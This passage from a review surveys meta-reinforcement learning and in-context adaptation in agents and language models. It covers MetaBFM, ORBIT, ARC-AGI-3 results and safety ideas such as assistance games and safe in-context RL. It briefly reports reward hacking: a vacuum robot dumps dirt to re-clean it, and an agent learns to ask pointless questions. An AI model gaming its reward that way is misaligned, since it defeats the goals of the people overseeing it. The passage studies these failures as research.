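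The reward is $e^{-d}$ at distance $d$ from the goal, plus a bonus at the goal itself. It rises from 0.37 at the start to 0.61 halfway there, so the agent can use it from the first step, wherever the goal is. The ordinary meta-learner still did poorly on goals in the excluded upper-left quarter, and MetaBFM did significantly better there when it relied on inference. In the other three quarters, MetaBFM nearly matched the ordinary meta-learner. The exploration bonus had probably taken the agent into the upper left during training, so it already knew the movements needed there even though the goals were new.

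The results were similar for a simulated two-legged walker. The researchers trained it on 10,000 random bodies, only to walk forwards, and tested it on new bodies. On the trained objective, MetaBFM matched the ordinary meta-learner when it followed the reward and was clearly weaker when it relied on inference. MetaBFM did better when the reward was for walking backwards, crouching, or walking in a crouch. The ordinary meta-learner did not respond to the new reward, while MetaBFM's inference mode kept improving. The reward for walking backwards is zero for walking forwards at 1 metre per second and half the maximum for standing still, so an agent that keeps walking forwards as trained scores lower than one that stands still.

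MetaBFM failed in both modes on the five new task families of Meta-World's ML45 test. The researchers then replaced the reward in all 50 environments with one for moving the robot's gripper to a hidden point. The inference mode improved steadily, while the other two stayed near chance. The researchers chose the points from places the arm had reached while exploring, so it already had the behaviour it needed and only had to find out which behaviour was rewarded. This test used a single training run.

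MetaBFM's users must also set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each new task, or find a rule for setting them, because inference is better for unfamiliar objectives and reward-following is better for familiar ones. Grigsby and colleagues did not solve this problem.

### Learning for longer than in training

Agents that adapt through memory, such as AdA, rarely keep improving far beyond the number of episodes they trained on. In the wind tasks, MetaBFM trained on three episodes but was still improving after more than 20. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that MetaBFM can do this because it estimates the objective outside the policy network. A regression can use 20 episodes of data as easily as three, but a memory network has to learn how to use a long history.

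Policies that keep learning for longer can perform worse early on. On Meta-World's 45 training families, versions of MetaBFM that settled quickly on an estimate of the objective soon stopped improving. Versions that kept trying different estimates did worse in the second episode but improved through 25 episodes.

### Training for tasks the designers did not have

If real training tasks are scarce, an algorithm can invent more. Ajay and colleagues train a policy against an adversary that chooses the tasks:

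$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{q \,:\, D(p \,\|\, q) \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim q}\big[\text{Regret}(\pi, T)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the training distribution, $q$ is the adversary's alternative to it, and regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward on task $T$. $D$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$, and $\epsilon$ limits this distance. The adversary favours tasks on which the policy adapts badly. To go beyond the training tasks, it uses a model of tasks learned from the agent's experience. For a simulated four-legged robot looking for a target, the imagined targets spread further outside the training circle as $\epsilon$ grew. Robust training usually makes a fixed policy more cautious, but this version makes an adaptive policy explore more widely.

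The right $\epsilon$ depends on how much the new tasks differ, which nobody knows in advance. A policy trained for too much change searches too widely and adapts slowly, while one trained for too little never searches in the right place. In their analysis of goal-finding, the extra loss grows roughly with the square root of the mismatch, so an $\epsilon$ that is wrong by a factor of nine makes the loss about three times as large as it would otherwise be. Their full method, DiAMetR, therefore trains several policies for increasing amounts of change. At test time it treats them as the arms of a bandit and learns from the rewards which one to use.

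DiAMetR matched or beat RL² and two related methods on four simulated control problems. Scores fell as the test tasks moved further from the training tasks, but DiAMetR's fell more slowly, so its lead grew. It used 250 trials, each of several episodes, to choose a policy, and the other methods fine-tuned on the same amount of experience. The comparison is fair, but 250 trials is far more than a few attempts, and that experience helps only if later tasks resemble those in the trials.

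Lee and Chung used a method that needs no experience of the test tasks. Their system summarises each training task as a list of numbers, $m_i$, and blends the lists into an imaginary task

$$\hat{m} = \sum_i w_i\, m_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Blending "go east" with "go north" gives "go north-east". A network then turns the blend into rewards, and the agent practises with these rewards alongside its real tasks. On the grid, the trained agent searched the 18 training cells first and then the other cells, like the Bayesian agent that had seen a few unusual goals. It reached an average of 19 of the 27 test goals.

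The weights can also produce tasks outside the range of the training tasks. For example, weights of 1.3 for east and −0.3 for north produce a task beyond "east", on the side away from "north". Using such weights raised the agent's scores on goals outside the training range but lowered them on goals inside it. In the method's other tests, the new tasks lay between the old ones, such as running speeds between a slow and a fast training range. The method beat the others that had not trained on the test tasks, but a version of VariBAD trained on the full range did best on all three simulated robot problems.

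MetaSTAR, the method in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also trains on imagined experience, using recorded data and a learned model of the environment. A penalty discourages overestimates of reward. On tasks outside its training range, MetaSTAR scored well within the first episode, whereas CORRO, a competing method that did adequately on familiar tasks, did much worse.

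### Between the training tasks and beyond them

Performance depends heavily on whether a new task lies between the training tasks or beyond them. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei and colleagues trained an adaptive policy on 20 tasks per problem and tested it on new tasks inside and outside the training range. The values outside the range still fell partly between training values in some problems, but went beyond all of them in others. The table shows Nakhaei and colleagues' average scores on the first attempt.

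| Problem | New tasks inside the range | New tasks outside it | Where the outside tasks lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, speed | 943 | 948 | Partly between training values |
| Cheetah, speed | 706 | 756 | Partly between training values |
| Walker, speed | 786 | 773 | Partly between training values |
| Finger, length and speed | 972 | 887 | Beyond them |
| Cheetah, length and speed | 935 | 866 | Beyond them |
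| Walker, length and speed | 937 | 788 | Beyond them |
| Ant, direction | 756 | 411 | Beyond them |

The variety of training tasks therefore matters as well as their number. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) reports that in a simple navigation problem, training on goals in all four directions consistently beat training on an incomplete or unbalanced set. AdA's larger pool of tasks probably helped partly because it left fewer gaps in the range of tasks covered.

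Entirely new kinds of task are much harder. Nakhaei and colleagues also tested six adaptive methods, all trained on recorded data, on Meta-World's new task families. With ten training families, success rates on the five new families ranged from 2.5% to 15%. With 45 training families, they ranged from 3.3% to 24%, and four of the six methods improved. The best method gained nine points on the new families, but its success rate on its training families fell from 83.5% to 58.7%. The recordings for some Meta-World tasks contained no successful attempts, which may have lowered every method's success rate.

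Even 45 task families leave wide gaps. A speed of 2 lies between 1 and 3, but no obvious task lies halfway between pressing a button and turning a dial. A method that interpolates between its training tasks can help only if the new task lies between them, and for a new manipulation skill this is hard to tell in advance.

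## Language models: learning from context or from new training

Training on 45 task families leaves wide gaps, partly because people have to build each family. Language models train on a large share of the text on the internet, which covers a far wider range of tasks, and they can adapt to tasks that nobody prepared them for. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then train it further, for example to follow instructions, and freeze its weights before release.

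A language model with frozen weights can still adapt to what is in its context, so it isn't a fixed policy. Suppose a user types "2 → 4" and asks which number goes with 5. The answer could be 7 if the rule is to add two, 10 if it is to double, or 25 if it is to square. If the user adds "3 → 9", only squaring fits of these rules. The added example determines the answer, although the weights and the question stay the same. The context window, which is the text a model can take as input at once, plays the same role as the recurrent memory in RL².

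### How pretraining produces adaptation

Pretraining has an outer and an inner loop, as meta-learning does, though nobody designed it that way. Each document is like a small task, and its opening gives information about the rest, such as the language, the subject and the names of the characters. The network can't have memorised an unfamiliar document, so it predicts the later parts well only if it uses the earlier ones. Ortega and colleagues' coin-tossing network learned to count heads for the same reason.

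Researchers disagree about what the network computes when it learns from context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, cite several accounts. Olsson and colleagues describe parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Xie and colleagues treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference about what kind of document the input is. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that it can approximate gradient descent inside the network, though Lampinen and colleagues note that the evidence comes from settings where gradient descent is the best method. Shen and colleagues question whether ordinary pretrained models work this way.

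The answer also depends on how varied the training data is. Raventós and colleagues, whom Lampinen and colleagues cite, trained transformers on simple regression problems. With few training problems, the networks behaved like a Bayesian estimator whose prior included only those problems. With enough, they also solved new problems, which that estimator could not. Memorisation in meta-learning follows the same pattern.

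A model may also use its context only to identify a task it learned in training. Younger and colleagues' Boolean network did this when it picked one of sixteen stored functions. A language model that translates into French after three examples has probably done the same, since its pretraining data contained plenty of French. Testing whether a model can learn from context therefore requires material that was not in its pretraining data.

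### The same facts by two routes

Lampinen and colleagues made up such material and gave it to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in two ways. In one, they put all or much of the training text in the model's context and asked questions about it. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the text and asked the same questions without the text in context. They scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it, so the model did not have to write its own.

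The first test used fictional celebrities. A training sentence might say that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the test then described the film's director and asked the model to choose from four names. The model was nearly always right when the training sentences were in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them, even though guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the words that came last in a training sentence, given the words before them. The fine-tuned model chose the names of other celebrities that had appeared at the ends of training sentences, whatever the description said. Berglund and colleagues had earlier named this failure the reversal curse.

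Other tests used nonsense words, so that nothing the model already knew could help:

- **Reversed comparisons.** From "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. Context did better than fine-tuning, but by less than with the celebrities.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and context did much better than fine-tuning.
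- **A hierarchy of 110 categories.** The researchers copied real relations among animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. Context had a moderate advantage on reversals and deductions. When training gave only a category's parent, as if it said that a robin is a bird and nothing else about robins, both routes did poorly.
- **An invented procedure.** The model had to apply rules resembling those of calculus in new combinations. Context did better here too, especially when there were few examples.

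The reversal curse also had exceptions in the hierarchy. Fine-tuning alone sometimes got reversals right, probably because other facts supported the same conclusion. For example, an article saying that eagles have wings helps a model connect eagles to birds, even if it has only seen "birds include eagles".

The model handled long inputs less well, which limits learning from context. For the largest datasets, the researchers gave it only one document in eight and relied on repetition between documents to cover the facts. They also found that nonsense names made in-context answers worse on the celebrity test, so their results may understate the advantage of context with ordinary words. They tested only Gemini models, on facts and rules, and did not test agents. They cite Mosbach and colleagues as arguing that learning from context and learning from new training are more alike than they seem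 on the more common kind of test, in which a model learns to label inputs from examples.

They then combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and separately gave it the whole dataset and asked what followed from each document given the others. They added these inferences to the training text and fine-tuned on everything. This worked far better than plain fine-tuning, and in many cases better than giving the model the documents in context. The inferences contain no new information, but they state what the original text only implied, and fine-tuning is good at learning what the text states. The extra computation happens once, during training, and the model can then answer without the documents.

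### Training a model to use its own attempts

Answering questions about a text is easier than finding out how an unfamiliar environment works. Tests on bandits have often found that language models explore unreliably unless developers train them to. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this training called ORBIT, which applies the training scheme of RL² to a pretrained model. The model gets three attempts at the same game, keeps all three in its context, and earns a point for each success.

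Rewarding all three attempts favours an agent that learns from its failures. Suppose a maze has three corridors, one of which leads to the goal, and the agent has time to try one corridor per attempt. An agent that takes the same corridor every time succeeds once in three attempts on average. An agent that tries a new corridor after each failure, and returns to the right one once it has found it, succeeds three, two or one times with equal probability, so twice on average. Both agents have the same chance of success on the first attempt, so rewarding only one attempt per maze would favour neither.

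ORBIT trained on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with habits. The tests used two games that were not in training, Maze and Mastermind. In Maze, the agent sees only the cells next to it and has nine moves per attempt. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per attempt to work out a hidden sequence. As a control, the researchers trained the same eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on the same five games with a reward for single attempts. The table gives the success rate on the third attempt.

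| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

On Maze, ordinary training accounts for 23 of the 33 points that ORBIT gained. It also taught most of the exploring. In its second attempt, after a failed first one, the model reached 1.6 new cells before the extra training, 4.1 after ordinary training and 4.7 after ORBIT. On Mastermind, only ORBIT helped. Mastermind is somewhat familiar, though, because Wordle players also work out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. That may be why ORBIT's advantage over ordinary training was so much larger there.

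Larger models gained more, mostly on the second and third attempts. A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI model, on average across the two games. For the comparison of sizes, Lin and colleagues reported scores from whichever stage of training had the best third attempt on the test games, so those scores are somewhat optimistic. The model's context window of about 32,000 tokens limited the experiments to three attempts, and training used only five games.

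Other recent work has had similar aims but tested generalisation less directly or with less success. According to Lin and colleagues, PAPRIKA (2025), which trains a model on preferences between its own recorded attempts, was also tested on new tasks but solved only 2% of Mastermind games. Iterative RMFT (2025) fine-tunes on the attempts with the least regret, mostly in bandits. PACEvolve (2026) uses an objective close to ORBIT's but was tested on its training environments.

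### ARC-AGI-3

The most demanding public test of adaptation to unfamiliar environments is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of small turn-based games. Players receive no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score among the leading models, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

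The scoring is strict. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model earns

$$\min\!\big(1,\ (h/a)^2\big).$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human it is compared with gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A score under 1% can therefore include some levels that the model finished very slowly. At launch, the human was the second-best of ten first-time players.

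The early failures were mostly errors of inference. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models usually saw correctly what an action did, such as rotating an object, but drew the wrong conclusions about how the game worked. Human-written software, in effect a fixed strategy, also failed to transfer in a test that The Decoder describes. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

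Scores then rose quickly, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 later that month and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Some of the rise came from changes to the models' memory. The official test software discarded each model's private reasoning after every action and cut off old history. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same weights, scored about three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and replace old history with summaries.

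ARC Prize now reports scores for both setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the model also keeps its private reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives three recent models' scores in the standard setup, and the table compares them with the best scores that ARC Prize lists.

| Model | Standard setup | Best listed score |
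|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that memory mattered more than extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes and was set to reason as long as possible. It scored 98.0% at low effort when an adapter kept its reasoning between steps. With the adapter, it also learned the games from less experience than people did, using fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. It wrote its notes in a private, algebra-like shorthand that recorded the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps of unfinished plans.

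These results are strong evidence that a model with frozen weights can work out the rules of a new environment from a modest amount of experience. It's less clear how far the ability extends. The test's format was public before developers built the recent models, so they could have trained them on similar games, though not on the hidden games themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, which is recognition rather than adaptation. In a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Stronger models released since the report may do better on such puzzles.

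ARC Prize points out that the games also have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness. Real environments change while the agent is learning about them, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that.

### Changing the weights after release

When its context is cleared, a model loses whatever it learned there from a game, and the next session starts from the same weights. Within a session, the context window limits how much of the game the model can keep. The largest windows hold one to two million tokens, and an agent that reads and writes 20,000 tokens an hour would fill two million in 100 hours. Summarising earlier text lets the agent continue for longer but loses detail.

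In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep building on past knowledge during use, a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought no special solution was needed, because larger systems with more context would become indistinguishable from human learners. The results on ARC-AGI-3 support Lambert's view for tasks that fit in one session, but the dispute is mainly about skills that take months to build.

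The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new erases what it learned before. This happens even in the one-weight example used for MAML. Task A has the loss $\theta^2$ and task B the loss $4(\theta - 10)^2$. After training on A, the weight is 0. Further training on B alone moves it to 10, which raises the loss on A from 0 to 100. A large network has enough weights to do well on both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't penalise a higher loss on A.

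Developers have several ways around this. They can mix old training data with the new, which in the example moves the weight to 8, with a loss of 64 on A and 16 on B. They can leave the old weights alone and train a small addition to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, $B$ might be 1,000 by 8 and $A$ might be 8 by 1,000, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. According to Transformer's article, this works for small updates but not for large changes of skill. Companies also store information in a database that the model can search, which leaves the weights frozen. Frozen weights also prevent hostile users from teaching a released model lasting bad behaviour.

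Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, goes further towards learning during use. It attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model, and the memory network updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Miconi and colleagues' networks also combine fixed and changing weights, but do so within each connection.

Test-time training avoids forgetting in a different way, because the system trains on the new problem before answering it and can then discard the changed weights. Researchers have used it most on the two older ARC tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. With three example pairs, a system can hide one answer, train itself to predict it from the others, and repeat this with the grids rotated or recoloured. A system of this kind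 scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and the top three entries in the following year's contest also relied on the technique, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a small transformer reached 44% after training from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using the example pairs of the test puzzles along with the ordinary training puzzles.

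A model with frozen weights can also do well on these puzzles. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 contest, whose system can run offline, scored 91.25% on the same kind of puzzle, up from 24% for the previous year's winner.

For the changes to last, a model needs good training material. Lampinen and colleagues used fixed prompts to produce theirs, while *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to produce it. Given a new passage, the model writes its own training notes, a copy of the model fine-tunes on them, and the copy then answers questions without the passage. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones. However, as updates accumulate, the model still forgets and does worse on earlier passages.

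## The argument that adaptive policies are safer

Although frozen weights protect a model from hostile users, there is also a safety argument for letting a system go on adapting, whether through its memory or its weights. The argument has four steps:

1. Many accidents happen because a system acts confidently in conditions that its training did not cover.
2. An adaptive policy can notice that its environment does not match its expectations.
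3. It can then change course, slow down or ask for help.
4. It therefore does less damage than a fixed policy, which carries on as before.

### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Ghosh and colleagues' picture-guessing agent often repeated the same wrong label until its guesses ran out, a harmless example of misplaced confidence. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, expect similar failures in real use, because a sufficiently general system will eventually meet situations unlike those in its training. They mention self-driving cars and surgical robots but give no figures on how many accidents such failures cause.

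Some failures occur even in familiar conditions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, even in a room it knows perfectly. Adaptation would only help the robot do the same in other rooms.

### Noticing the mismatch

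An adaptive policy can detect some changes that a fixed one can't, such as a reversed motor, because it keeps a record of its actions and their results. When a change is visible at once, a fixed policy may be enough with an alarm that stops the robot if an image looks unlike those in training.

Such alarms can fail, as Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin was in random places. The agent had learned to run right, and it ignored the coin. When they let it hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure which action to take, even rare requests raised its score. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and asking at random moments worked better. A separate detector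 of unusual images did about as well as random asking.

The network probably had no representation of the coin, because running right was enough to earn the reward in training. To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained a helper on the test levels to decide when to ask. With the game's images as input, the helper asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the agent's internal features as input, it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent.

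An agent that keeps learning may still recover after it passes the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes one that kept learning in the changed levels without any reward information. It returned for the coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck.

Language models also have trouble noticing when they are unsure. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) instructed three models that process images and text to ask for clarification when uncertain what a description referred to. The models often failed to recognise their uncertainty and ask a suitable question. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), three models asked more often when they were less sure which piece a user meant, and nearly all their questions named the piece that could cause confusion. But their uncertainty was too weak a signal to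 cleanly separate good moves from bad ones. These experiments included GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models, so newer ones may do better.

### Changing course

The evidence that adaptive policies can recover is strongest when a robot's body or surroundings change. LocoFormer's two-legged robot learned from its falls how to walk, and plastic networks coped with a leg injury that stopped fixed networks. In both cases the goal stayed the same and the policy had to find another way to reach it. The researchers measured how well the robots walked but did not measure how much damage they did while learning.

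A fixed policy trained for the worst case also slows down, but it is cautious everywhere. An adaptive policy has the advantage that it can stop being cautious once it has identified what kind of environment it is in.

### Learning what people want

Adaptation could also help a system pursue the right goal. A policy that is uncertain about what people want can learn this from them during use, but one that treats its reward function as certain has no incentive to.

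Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this idea as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these as it watches the human act. The problem resembles the epistemic POMDP, except that the goal is hidden instead of the rules of the environment.

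In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. A robot that ignores the human does best by making 50 of each, which earns 50 points. If the human makes two of whichever item they prefer, the robot can make 90 of the same item and earn 67.5 points on average.

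The person can raise the total further by teaching the robot. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 points and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two paperclips. The robot would then make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 points, but a robot that interprets that choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50.

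### Asking before acting

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance with a simpler approach, reward learning. A reward learner first works out what the person wants, then acts on its conclusion. An assistant does both together, so it can plan to ask questions later.

On the podcast TalkRL, Shah gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her, and then add the filling. A reward learner can't plan this way because it has to finish learning what she wants before it starts to bake.

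Suppose the right pie earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 5, and a question loses 1 because it interrupts Alice. If the three fillings are equally likely, guessing earns 0 on average and asking earns 9. If the robot thinks its best guess is right with probability $p$, it expects $15p - 5$ points from guessing, so it should ask whenever $p$ is below 14/15, or about 93%.

The robot's caution depends on the accuracy of its probabilities. If it wrongly believes that Alice wants apple with probability 95%, it expects 9.25 points from guessing and doesn't ask. If the three fillings are actually equally likely, it earns 0 on average, the same as a robot that never considers asking.

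Shah describes two other advantages of assistance. The robot asks only questions that matter to its plans, so it won't ask where Alice would hide from Martians unless they are likely to land. It can also learn by watching her, so it can fetch a mixing bowl when it sees her collecting ingredients. Shah says the paper analyses ideal agents and does not cover how to build them.

### Tests of learning goals during use

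Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In this game, an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. They trained a network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, and used its predictions to search for useful actions. They compared this assistant with one that learned by imitating a human helper. The table shows results with a simulated person and houses that were not in training.

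| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitation of a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built some walls one block too high and a player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

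The imitating assistant also had a memory, so the result supports training an assistant to infer goals, but not choosing adaptive policies over fixed ones. The test provides little evidence about preventing harm, because it measured how much work the assistant saved, and a misplaced block is easy to remove.

An assistant with a wrong model of people can be worse than no assistant. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the person was still learning which arm was best, and could do worse with an assistant that ignored this than with no help. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that a slightly wrong estimate of someone's goals can lead to harmful help. It proposes that assistants instead increase people's influence over what happens next, which does not require inferring their goals.

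Recent work applies these ideas to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game and tests the assistant on simulated users that differ from its model of them. But training with simulated users can go wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user was so cooperative that the agent learned to ask repeatedly whether there was anything else to add. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user.

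*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) checked for this problem by examining 667 answers that a simulated user gave to each of two trained assistants. The assistants had asked for nearly all the details they obtained, either specifically or by topic, and the simulated user volunteered at most 3% of them. This is evidence that the assistants learned to ask useful questions, though real users may answer differently.

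### Errors that nobody can undo

An adaptive policy often has to fail before it adapts. Suppose a fixed policy fails in all ten attempts at a task, and an adaptive one fails only in the first two. If each failure breaks a cup, the adaptive policy breaks eight fewer cups. If a failure destroys the robot, adaptation doesn't help, because both policies fail on the first attempt.

Plaut and colleagues call the extreme case "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. Under some, an agent in Hell counts as successful, because no other policy could do better from there.

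In Plaut and colleagues' solution, when the agent's situation is unlike any it knows, it asks a mentor to show it what to do. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls towards zero, provided that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. A fixed policy could also ask for help, but it can't remember the answer, so it would need to ask again whenever the same situation came up.

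The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions that describe a situation, $n$, increases. The bound on the agent's average shortfall shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when $n$ is 1, and about four million times as many when $n$ is 10. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proves that an agent must either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Both results are theoretical and assume that a competent mentor is always available.

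### Adapting within a safety budget

Safe in-context reinforcement learning limits the harm an agent does while it adapts, without a mentor. After each action the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, and it has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its costs within a budget $\delta$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta \;\text{ for every episode } k.$$

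Here $G_c(\tau_k)$ is the total cost of episode $k$, and $G(\tau_k)$ is again its return. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) introduced this problem and a method for it called SCARED. SCARED trains a policy with a memory on many tasks and penalises only the episodes that exceed the cost budget. The policy also receives this budget as an input.

One test uses a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. The agent sees only its own position, and each step onto an obstacle costs 1. Most obstacles and goals were near the centre, where the agent starts, during training, but near the edges in the test. SCARED's returns rose and its costs fell from one episode to the next, and its returns were higher when it had a larger budget. Two methods that adapted by changing their weights did not achieve both high returns and low costs.

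*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) adds a shield to SCARED. Before each action, a group of networks predicts the future cost of several candidate actions, and the shield uses the highest prediction for each. If that prediction exceeds the remaining budget by $x$, the shield multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-x}$. Suppose SCARED gives two actions equal weight, the remaining budget is 3, and the predicted costs are 2 and 5. The shield multiplies the second action's weight by $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, so its probability falls from 50% to 12%.

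The table gives Kwon and colleagues' average results per episode, with SCARED alone first and SCARED with the shield second.

| Task | Change in the test | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Obstacles and goals near the edges | 0.62 → 0.90 | 1.66 → 0.87 |
| Point robot | Obstacles and goals near the edges | Higher early on | 4.00 → 2.99 |
| Car | Obstacles and goals near the edges | Higher early on | 2.95 → 2.37 |
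| Ant | New speed limit, same range | 248 → 324 | 1.34 → 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | New speed limit, same range | 253 → 154 | 1.84 → 0.35 |

The cost figures leave out the first two episodes for the point robot and the first episode for the car. In those episodes the shield's costs were higher than SCARED's, and early mistakes matter most when an error is permanent. On HalfCheetah, the shield was too cautious, probably because its predictions were least accurate there. The shield makes risky actions less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Kwon and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees safety.

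An average cost can also hide serious failures. If nine episodes have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 50, the average is 5, which meets a budget of 5. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), the same group therefore also measured how often each policy went over budget and by how much. They tested a penalty on costly actions that increases after an episode goes over budget and decreases after one that stays under.

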